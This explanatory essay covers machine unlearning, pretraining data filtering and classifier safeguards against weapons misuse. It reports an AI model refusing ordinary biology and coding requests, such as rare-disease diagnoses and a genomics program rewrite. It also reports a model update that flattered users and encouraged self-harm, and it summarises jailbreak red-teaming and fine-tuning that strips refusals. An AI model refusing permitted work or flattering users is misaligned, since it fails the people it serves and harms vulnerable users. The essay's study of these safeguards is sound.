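# Whether training data can be taken back out of an AI model, and what to leave out beforehand

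## How data enters a model and what "irreversible" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from trillions of words, many of them from the web, and no developer can read them all beforehand. The developer may later regret having used some of that text, such as home addresses, a copyrighted novel, or laboratory methods that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers disagree about how to prepare for this. Some would leave risky text out before training begins. Others would include it and control how people use the finished model, or train the model in a way that lets them remove the text later. The choice depends largely on whether a developer can undo training on a text. People often call such training irreversible, but they use the word for several different difficulties.

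### From documents to weights

Before training, developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token the probability p, its error is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The algorithm works out how the error would change if each of the model's weights were slightly different. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that set the strength of the connections inside the model. The algorithm averages the result (the gradient) over a batch of text and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

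new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient over the batch

The model has no separate store of text. Anything it retains from a document, including passages it can repeat word for word, is held as changes to these numbers.

A single document contributes very little to training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training run at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its data and code along with its models. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text in batches of 8 million tokens, which makes well over 600,000 successive updates. A web page of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies one eight-thousandth of the average behind a single update, and that update changes weights that every other page also affects.

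In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining a partly trained model with 7 billion weights and inserted short passages about invented things, such as a fortieth government of Mars. After each update, they measured the probability the model gave to the right ending of a sentence on the subject. The probability jumped soon after the model trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When the researchers repeated a passage ten times, at intervals of 100 updates, the small gains accumulated. The immediate gain was largest for sentences in their original wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that combined several sentences of the passage. A model thus learns a fact that many pages mention through many small gains, each of which is partly lost as it trains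 on other text.

This is one reason why a document's effect can't be found in any one place in the finished model. The other is that each update depends on the ones before it. The algorithm computes each gradient from the weights that all the earlier batches produced, so if a page had been missing in the second week, every later update would have been slightly different. The effect of the page is the difference between two whole training runs, one with it and one without. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's answers back to its training data, likewise says that the most rigorous way to measure the influence of one example is to retrain without it. Nobody can afford to do this repeatedly for a large language model, so researchers use approximations, including the one *STRIDE* proposes.

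### From pretraining to release

Pretraining produces what developers call a base model, which has broad knowledge but no set way of responding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. It adjusts the same weights, usually at a fraction of the cost. In the run that Ettinger and colleagues describe, pretraining and two shorter stages that extended it took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

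The developer then releases the model in one of two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send their questions over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and modify the weights. After release, developers improve their models mostly by fine-tuning them further or connecting them to a database of recent facts, which avoids a second pretraining run. Several successive versions may therefore be built from one pretraining run and share whatever data went into it.

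### Exclusion, unlearning and exact unlearning

Suppose a corpus contains forty pages about Quellby, a fictional town. They give the year it was founded, its mayor's name and the date of its pear festival. A developer wants a model that contains no information about Quellby.

Exclusion, also known as data filtering, means removing the forty pages before the model trains on them. A real corpus is so large that software has to find the pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter meant to keep certain biology out of a model. In one version, a keyword list flagged documents and a small language model judged which of those to drop. A stricter version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Any filter will remove some pages it should keep and keep some it should remove. If it misses a page on Quellby, that page affects the model's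 weights like any other.

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already trained on the pages, so that it behaves as if it had never trained on them. The forty pages form the *forget set*, the data whose influence should be removed. The *retain set* is the data whose influence should stay, and here it would include pages about real towns, other festivals and growing pears. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common method that lowers the model's error on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. If the developer pushes too hard on the forget set, the model gets worse at other things, but pushing too gently leaves in place what it learned about Quellby.

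Exact unlearning sets a stricter standard, and the simplest way to meet it is to retrain from scratch without the forget set. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as those the original training procedure produces from the corpus without the forget set. A weaker, approximate standard requires that, for every set S of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in S is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are the same.

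Even exact unlearning removes only the influence of particular documents. If a travel page in the retain set names the mayor of Quellby, a model retrained without the forty pages may still learn the name from it. To keep the knowledge itself out of a model, a developer has to find every page that states it or allows it to be inferred, whether excluding data before the first training run or retraining later.

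*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" for reverting the effects of a piece of training data on a learned model. Cao and Yang treated retraining from scratch as the naive solution and proposed a faster one for algorithms that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, they subtract its term from each sum and recompute the model. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, this cut the time from over a day to less than a second. The method doesn't work for language model pretraining because there is no fixed term to subtract. The gradient from each page depends on the weights at that moment, which depend on all the training before it.

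Asking the model about Quellby is a weak test of whether unlearning has worked, since a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information. In a stronger test, called a *relearning attack*, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little related text and watches how quickly the missing knowledge returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the forget set into two parts that overlap as little as possible in content, fine-tunes the model on the larger part (80%) and tests it only on the smaller. For Quellby, the tester might fine-tune on pages about the mayor and the festival and then ask what year Quellby was founded. Nobody could find or guess the year from those pages, so a correct answer would mean that it was still in the weights. Without the split, the tester could not tell whether the model had kept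 the fact or just learned it again.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Including data in training is irreversible in the technical sense if nobody can find the data's influence in the weights and delete it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method they surveyed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be removed (the "forget set"). Facts share weights, so trying to change one can disturb unrelated ones.

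*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested the "locate" part directly. Such a test is normally impossible because nobody knows which weights hold a given fact, so the researchers built models in which they did know. They continued the pretraining of two existing models and let the personal details of invented people change only weights they had picked at random in advance. Then they applied three leading unlearning methods and checked whether each had mainly altered those weights. On their scale, 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means none. On the smaller model, with email addresses as the target, the best of the three scored 0.515. A simple method given the locations of those weights scored 0.915, and the details were also harder to recover afterwards.

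The methods barely beat chance even though the information had a definite location, and in an ordinary model it may have none, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. But the success of the informed method suggests that deletion fails because the information's location is unknown, and that technical irreversibility is a limit of current methods that could change. It would change sooner if developers decided before training where in the model certain data should go.

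In the economic sense, a developer can undo the inclusion, but only by paying for retraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, for some 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. That covers applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. No company will spend that to remove the pages on Quellby, but one might to remove a large collection of dangerous documents. It can remove both at little extra cost when it next trains a model from scratch. Correcting errors of exclusion also takes retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter's failure may only come to light at the end of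 a long training run, when the remedy may be to start again.

One sense of "irreversible" concerns copies of a released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Websites that host models can take one down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and pass it on. This is true however the model stores knowledge, so even a perfect method of unlearning would leave the copies already in circulation unchanged.

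### Closed and downloadable models

The technical difficulty of removing data is the same for both kinds of model, since both store what they learn in shared weights. The two kinds differ in the other two senses of "irreversible."

If a developer replaces a closed model within months, the inclusion of regretted data can be irreversible only for that model's lifetime. When the replacement comes from a fresh pretraining run, the developer was going to pay for that run anyway, so leaving out the data adds only the cost of filtering. Once the old model is switched off, users can no longer access what the model learned from that data, unless someone has stolen the weights. This doesn't apply if the new version is a fine-tuned form of the old model, because it then inherits the old model's pretraining.

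The developer of a downloadable model can pay for the same retraining and publish a clean version, but the old version will still be available. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it had published and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. The GPT-4o case shows how easily a company can withdraw a closed model, but it is not an example of removing data, because the restored version kept whatever it had learned in pretraining.

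Withdrawing a closed model offers less protection than it seems to. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced downloadable models lag the best proprietary ones by only several months. If a company withdraws a closed model because of what the model learned, a downloadable model that learned the same things from the same public web pages may soon be available.

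### An asymmetry still to be tested

The case for leaving risky data out at first assumes that excluding data is easier to reverse than including it. On this view, a developer can add excluded data later through further training, but can reliably remove included data only by retraining the model without it. Once the weights are published, a mistaken inclusion could not be corrected.

Both halves are empirical claims, and neither is obvious. The claim about removal depends on how well unlearning works, which relearning attacks can measure. The claim about addition has some initial support. Chang and colleagues compared the same model at three points in its pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and found no significant difference in how strongly it learned a new fact. But they tested isolated, invented facts, in short passages mixed into ordinary training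 text. A field such as virology is different, because a model trained on it early can use it to learn much of the later material, and late fine-tuning may not make up for missing that.

The easier it is to add missing knowledge through further training, the less protection exclusion gives a downloadable model, because anyone with the weights can do that training, including the people the developer wanted to keep the knowledge from. Exclusion can be both correctable and protective only if adding the data back is easy for the developer and hard for an attacker.

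## The case for leaving risky data out first

Researchers who want risky data left out of training point to the failures of other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues write on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that releases open-weight models, that "eliminating concerning data from pretraining should be the first step" in preventing dangerous capabilities. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or screen requests before they reach it. Both methods leave the knowledge in the model's weights, and users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past them. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question about bombs but is of little use to a bomb-maker because it has never learned how to build one.

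This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can screen requests only while it runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the screening and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and people who fine-tune for innocent reasons can weaken the safeguards by accident. O'Brien and colleagues explain this with earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Other researchers had tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but several hundred steps of further fine-tuning undid them. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reported that Stephen Casper, who co-led the EleutherAI study, wanted models that are "not only safe off the shelf, but also resist harmful tampering".

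Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not release its weights and so could rely more on screening, but its researchers made a similar argument in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that existing unlearning methods struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities. They therefore chose to "tackle this risk at its source" and filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As a compromise, they considered labeling each document by quality during training and later using the labels to steer what the model writes. They objected that the model would still learn the harmful content, so a jailbreak might bring it out. According to Goldman, OpenAI also filtered its data, reusing the weapons filters from GPT-4o when it prepared the training data for its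 open-weight model.

Neither research team presents exclusion as sufficient by itself. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user provides, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They also suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data. A general tendency, such as writing abusively, does not depend on exact facts, and leaving out abusive text may not prevent it. Chen and colleagues add that some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, and leave open how precisely a developer can target the harmful part.

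These reasons suggest that excluding risky data is safer than the alternatives, but they do not explain why a developer should give up useful data that will probably turn out to be harmless. The precautionary position also needs an argument about decisions under uncertainty, which economists worked out in the 1970s for forests and wild land.

### The value of waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a proposal to develop a natural area. The development would be irreversible and its consequences uncertain, but better information about them would arrive with time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often simplify such a choice by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average and picking the option with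 the highest total. Henry proved that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The averages don't show what the planner can do later. A planner who has kept the forest can study new evidence and still build the road, but once the trees are gone, that evidence is useless. Keeping the forest therefore has extra value because the planner can act on what they learn, and a calculation that fixes both decisions today leaves that value out. Henry called the resulting shift towards caution the "irreversibility effect".

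Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument in a model with two periods. Developing the land now brings a known benefit B in the first period. In the second period the development is worth β, a gain, with probability p, or α, a loss (a negative number), with probability 1 − p. The decision-maker has three prospects to compare:

- Develop now: B + pβ + (1 − p)α.
- Wait, and learn before the second period whether development is good or bad: pβ, since the decision-maker then develops only in the good case.
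- Wait, but learn nothing: the larger of 0 and pβ + (1 − p)α, since the decision must rest on the average.

The difference between the second and the third is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = pβ − max(0, pβ + (1 − p)α)

This value is positive as long as both outcomes are possible. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action. It requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, because without that opportunity the second and third prospects are the same.

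### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train a model on a collection of virology papers. The numbers here are invented. The papers make the model more useful, which is worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 0.2 probability that they prove harmful in the second period, causing a loss of 80. If the developer leaves them out at first, it learns before the second period whether they are harmful and can then add them at a loss of 2.

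| Choice | Papers harmless (0.8) | Papers harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never include | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Include now | 20 | 20 − 80 = −60 | 4 |
| Leave out, then decide | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

If the developer thinks it must include the papers now or never, it includes them, because 4 is better than nothing. If it can wait, waiting is better. It gives up 10 in the first period and loses another 2 by adding harmless papers late, but it avoids the loss of 80.

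The quasi-option value here is the full 6.4, because a developer that left the papers out and learned nothing would do best never to add them, and would end up with 0. The advantage of waiting over including is smaller, at 6.4 − 4 = 2.4. Economists have confused these two quantities. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, makes the same distinction. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already preserved the land, while the measure named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gives the net value of preserving it.

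The difference matters because a positive quasi-option value does not settle the decision. If the probability of harm were 0.1, including the papers would be worth 20 − 8 = 12 and waiting would be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With these payoffs, the developer should include the papers whenever the probability of harm is below one in six. Arrow and Fisher made the general point in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, where they say that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the decision-maker then weighs them against the costs as usual.

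### How good removal would have to be

So far the developer has had no way to take the papers out again. Now suppose that it can use unlearning if they prove harmful. Unlearning costs 5, forfeits the papers' benefit in the second period, and removes a share s of the harm, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all. In the harmful case the developer gets 10 − 5 − 80(1 − s), and the expected value of including becomes:

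0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 − 5 − 80(1 − s)) = 1 + 16s

If s is below about 0.19, unlearning would lower the value of inclusion, so the developer would not use it and inclusion would still be worth 4. Above that, inclusion becomes more valuable as removal improves. It is worth more than waiting, which is worth 6.4, when s exceeds about 0.34, and it is worth 17 with complete removal. The case for exclusion in this example therefore depends on how well removal works.

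The share of the harm that unlearning must remove rises with the size of the possible loss, so a method that is good enough for an embarrassing mistake may be useless for a catastrophic one. If the loss is L, including the data and relying on unlearning beats waiting only if the remaining harm, (1 − s) × L, is less than 53. Unlearning therefore has to remove about a third of the harm when the loss is 80, but more than 93% when the loss is 800.

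The share s also depends on more than how well the unlearning method works. Harm done before the developer notices the problem lowers s, as does harm done with copies the developer can't reach. For an open-weight model, such copies could bring s close to zero.

The example favors exclusion by assuming that leaving the papers out prevents all the harm. The filter may miss some papers, the model may infer facts from the documents that remain, and someone with the weights may train the knowledge back in. If exclusion prevents only a share f of the harm, and what slips through brings no benefit, waiting is worth 6.4 − 16(1 − f). This is better than plain inclusion only if f is above 0.85. With a weak filter, the developer can therefore lose the first period's benefit without preventing enough harm to justify the loss.

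### Losses on the other side

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. He gives the example of a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska, which means five years without that oil. In the virology example, the developer never recovers the first period's 10. If the papers would have helped a hospital laboratory identify an outbreak in that period, adding them afterwards is too late.

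The loss from adding data late is just as important, and the estimate of 2 may be far too low. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than including the data without unlearning only if that loss is less than 5. It should include any weakness in virology that results from training on the data late. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree because delay can gradually reduce the total benefit and sometimes eliminates the opportunity altogether.

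Developers of closed models may have a cheaper way to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use material in a separate database that the model can access only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then use the papers without the developer training the model on them, and the developer could shut off access if something went wrong. This works because a filtered model can still use information supplied in its context, which also limits how much protection filtering gives an open-weight model.

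Filtering also differs from the simple theory in that it can be done by degrees. The filter of Chen and colleagues scores each document for harmfulness, and the developer chooses how high a score to tolerate. Fisher and Hanemann's model, by contrast, assumes that benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. The prospect of learning more does not always justify a stricter filter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how much of a possibly toxic substance people should consume while scientists are still working out its effects. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting back early only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people respond to a less certain future by saving more, and risk aversion measures how strongly they dislike a gamble.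 Gollier and colleagues call this condition restrictive but plausible.

### Harms that appear only in use

The theory also assumes that information arrives while the decision-maker waits. That assumption fails if the only way to discover a harm is to include the data. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and accept Freeman's objection that it strengthens the case for some development. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to be worth extracting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields the information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

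In the virology example, if leaving out the papers means the developer learns nothing about them, it has no reason to wait. Its choice is again between 0 and 4, so it includes them.

Fisher and Hanemann reply that this situation is less common than it seems. When the uncertainty is about environmental damage, they argue, the information usually comes from separate research that requires no development, such as biological studies of the medicinal properties of wild plants. They add that even under dependent learning, it matters how much development is needed to learn something. Freeman assumed that even the smallest amount reveals everything. If so, a very small trial is enough, and the chance to learn does not justify full development.

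Developers can learn much about the effects of training data before they release a model. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and compared their knowledge of weapons-related subjects. A developer can run such a test privately on a small model and then delete the model. In the example, a trial that reveals whether the papers are harmful is worth up to 2.4 to the developer, because waiting and then deciding with that information is better by that amount than including the papers without it. But such a trial measures only a model's knowledge. It can't show who will misuse that knowledge, how often, or whether they could have done the same with a search engine. Developers can learn some of this only when the public uses the model, so the objection still holds for those questions.

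If a developer has to learn about risks from how people use its model, it can limit the harm by first offering a closed model to a limited group and watching for misuse. Once it publishes the weights, it sees much less of what users do.

### Developers who retrain often

Two periods poorly describe a company that replaces its closed models every few months with freshly pretrained ones. The company faces the choice again each time, and the replacement achieves much of what unlearning would, at no separate cost. If the replacement arrives in time to prevent half the harm, s is 0.5 without any unlearning method, above the example's threshold of 0.34.

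Frequent retraining also makes exclusion easier to correct, since the company can put harmless papers back in the next run. This weakens the argument from irreversibility on both sides, so the decision depends more on the ordinary benefits and harms during one model's lifetime. A very large loss could still justify exclusion, because a single model may cause it before its replacement is ready. None of this applies to open-weight models.

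### The precautionary principle and its critics

People who defend exclusion sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting before the evidence is complete. Some versions are much stricter than Arrow and Fisher's argument. Sunstein (2003) describes one that tells people to be cautious until someone has established that an activity is safe, and sums it up as "better safe than sorry". Applied to training data, it would require a developer to leave out any document that it couldn't show to be harmless. Neither EleutherAI's researchers nor Anthropic's apply such a strict rule. Both teams measured whether filtering made their models less useful, which wouldn't have mattered under that rule.

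The standard objection, which Sunstein raised against the principle in general, is that such a rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Training on the virology papers might help someone make a weapon, but leaving them out might deprive doctors of a model that could have helped them contain an epidemic. Nobody can establish beforehand that either course is safe, so a developer that followed the rule consistently could neither include the papers nor exclude them. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by considering only one set of risks, and the rule gives them no reason to pick that set over the other.

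Defenders can reply by narrowing the principle. The Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment from 1992, holds that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, as Sunstein notes. This leaves room to weigh costs. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) also proposes a version for irreversible harm. Under this version, regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. In climate policy this means taking precautions before the science is settled, or "act, then learn". For a model developer, the early precaution is to filter the training data, which takes computing power and may make the model less useful.

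This narrower principle does not forbid everything, because it compares how hard each choice is to undo, and one is usually harder than the other. If a developer trains an open-weight model on a collection of weapons research, that can't be undone, but a decision to leave the collection out probably can be, with some effort. If both choices risk irreversible deaths, as they might with the virology papers, the principle doesn't automatically favor exclusion. The developer then has to estimate how likely and how large the losses are on each side, as in the worked example.

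Some losses are also hard to put on a single scale. Sunstein distinguishes option value from a second meaning of "irreversible", in which a loss differs in kind from the things offered in exchange for it. The main example is the extinction of a species. People who hold this view need not think that a species is infinitely valuable, only that money does not replace it. In the virology example, the 10 might stand for time saved by thousands of students and the 80 for deaths in an epidemic. A developer can use the calculation to see when waiting is worthwhile at that rate of exchange, but choosing the rate is a moral judgement.

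## The case for including the data and controlling its use

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can train on the virology papers and guard against misuse by checking what people ask the model and what it answers. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, defended this approach in a 2026 post on X explaining why the company had decided that data filtering was not the right protection against chemical and biological weapons.

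Wei granted that the main advantage of exclusion is that a model can't reveal what it never learned, even if someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, its models lost little of their ability in these fields. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei expected that a filter broad enough to work would also remove so much biology and chemistry that models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also thought that gaps in a model's knowledge would matter less as models got better at doing their own research. Anthropic therefore preferred classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, because it can adapt them to different threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak.

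### Where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Much of the knowledge that would help a weapons maker also helps doctors and drug developers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that removed papers on toxins or growing pathogens would also remove some of the knowledge behind vaccines and medicines. Computer security has the same problem, since a description of a software flaw helps attackers as well as the people who repair it.

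Whether an answer is dangerous often depends on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) objects that unlearning can't take this context into account. The objection applies equally to excluding the data, because both methods withhold the knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

A screen can treat the two differently. By September 2026 Anthropic was offering one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can use, differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic asked Mythos to design proteins that would bind to 12 chosen targets, the first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A company that had filtered out the relevant biology would have to train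 a second model to offer scientists this kind of help, which is why Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument".

### What the unpublished experiments leave open

Wei based the claims about narrow and broad filters on experiments but gave no figures for them. The claims also seem to conflict with the company's published study of August 2025, in which Chen and colleagues reported that filtering removed a third of a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, while preserving its useful capabilities. Both accounts could be true, since a model that keeps two thirds of that margin may still be too dangerous to release without other safeguards. Outsiders would need Wei's figures to tell whether this explains the difference.

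Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, had welcomed the August study in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread of research notes, because its results resembled those of *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience but wanted more evidence before changing position on filtering. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had filtered with a simple list of blocked words or in several stages. O'Brien also asked whether it had measured dangerous abilities with textbook-style questions or with practical tasks designed by experts.

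O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the text it removed. A developer that wants to train on the same amount of text as before has to fill the gap. O'Brien's team used extra general biology and found that this prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Their model, with 7 billion weights, then scored close to chance on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge, with no notable loss on a standard biology test. If Anthropic filled the gap with unrelated text, its broad filters may have seemed to cause more loss of harmless knowledge than they had to.

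O'Brien's result doesn't refute Wei, because the model was small by the standards of leading companies and, as O'Brien accepts, multiple-choice tests have many limitations. But part of Wei's case is only a forecast that further progress would mean removing a very broad range of science. Wei wrote that Anthropic could have made more progress with more research.

### Models that can look things up

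Wei's argument about research applies however good the filter is. Even a model with no dangerous knowledge in its weights could search the web and reason from what it found. To prevent this, a developer would have to screen the model's conversations or train it to refuse. If those safeguards work, the developer may not need the filter as well.

The filter would be redundant if the screen never failed. If the screen is imperfect, an attacker who gets past it once still has to bring the knowledge the filter removed into the conversation, which gives the screen more chances to detect the attack. How much protection this adds depends on how easily the model can find and understand that material.

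*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from the training text became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of sizes. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that more capable models will simply infer what a filter left out, but it does not address Wei's point about search.

### How classifiers screen a conversation

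A classifier of this kind is usually a smaller AI model that scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful. Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and block. They generate example conversations from these rules and train the classifier on those examples. Then they choose a threshold, and the system blocks any conversation that scores above it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions.

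The first version, which Anthropic presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier can miss a disguised harmful answer if it doesn't also read the request. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together and keeps checking while the model writes.

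Running a second AI model on every conversation is expensive, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. This check, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, and so costs almost nothing extra. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations on to the classifier. For those, the system combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

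The whole system needed about 3.5% as much computing power as the older pair. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

### How often classifiers fail

To test the system, Cunningham and colleagues had people search for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one such vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and it did not work on all eight questions. Testers had found 13 in the older system in 695,000 attempts.

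That is roughly a fourfold improvement per attempt, though a rate based on one success is very uncertain. Experts outside the main testing program also broke an intermediate version of the system on all the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers may therefore stop most people who try, but not the skilled and well-funded attackers who could do the most with an answer.

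A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a much higher rate in scientific conversations. In the month-long trial, the system would have refused only 0.05% of conversations, against 0.38% for the first version, but most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or even science. If one in a hundred concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those, the system would refuse 5% of biology conversations. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported some of this concentration. Its classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of a set of chemistry questions that the model itself had not refused.

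With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. It blocked almost all biology questions at launch so that people in other fields could use the model while Anthropic refined the classifier. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on eight sets of medical and biological questions. On six of them, it refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions. The refusal rate was highest for diagnosing rare diseases, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. When Fable 5 did answer, it generally matched or beat the other models. The researchers could not inspect the classifier, but the rare disease refusals came before the model had written anything, which suggests that a filter separate from the model blocked those questions.

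The classifier also affected people who weren't asking about biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to rewrite a genomics program in another programming language. The system immediately refused on safety grounds and offered to pass the request to an older model.

Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier in August that cut these interventions by about 85%. Even so, the system still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, and the company said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Dangerous and legitimate biology overlap, so the classifier, like data filtering, restricted useful work along with harmful work. Scientists without special access therefore gained little from the knowledge in the model's weights.

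The virology example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose a screen stops a share c of the harm and blocks a share b of the useful answers. With the earlier benefit of 20 and expected harm of 16, including the papers behind the screen is worth:

20(1 − b) − 16(1 − c)

If the screen stops 90% of the harm, including the data is better than waiting, which is worth 6.4, as long as the screen blocks less than 60% of useful answers. A fairly clumsy screen is good enough in this case. But if the possible loss is 800, even a screen that never blocked a useful answer would have to stop more than 91.5% of the harm to be better than waiting.

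### Changing the safeguards after release

A developer has to choose its filter before pretraining, often many months before anyone uses the model. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, names this as a distinct downside of filtering. A developer can change a classifier without changing the model. Adjusting the classifier's threshold means changing one number, which can be done within days. Anthropic's new biology classifier took several weeks because the company rewrote the rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, but it did not have to retrain Fable.

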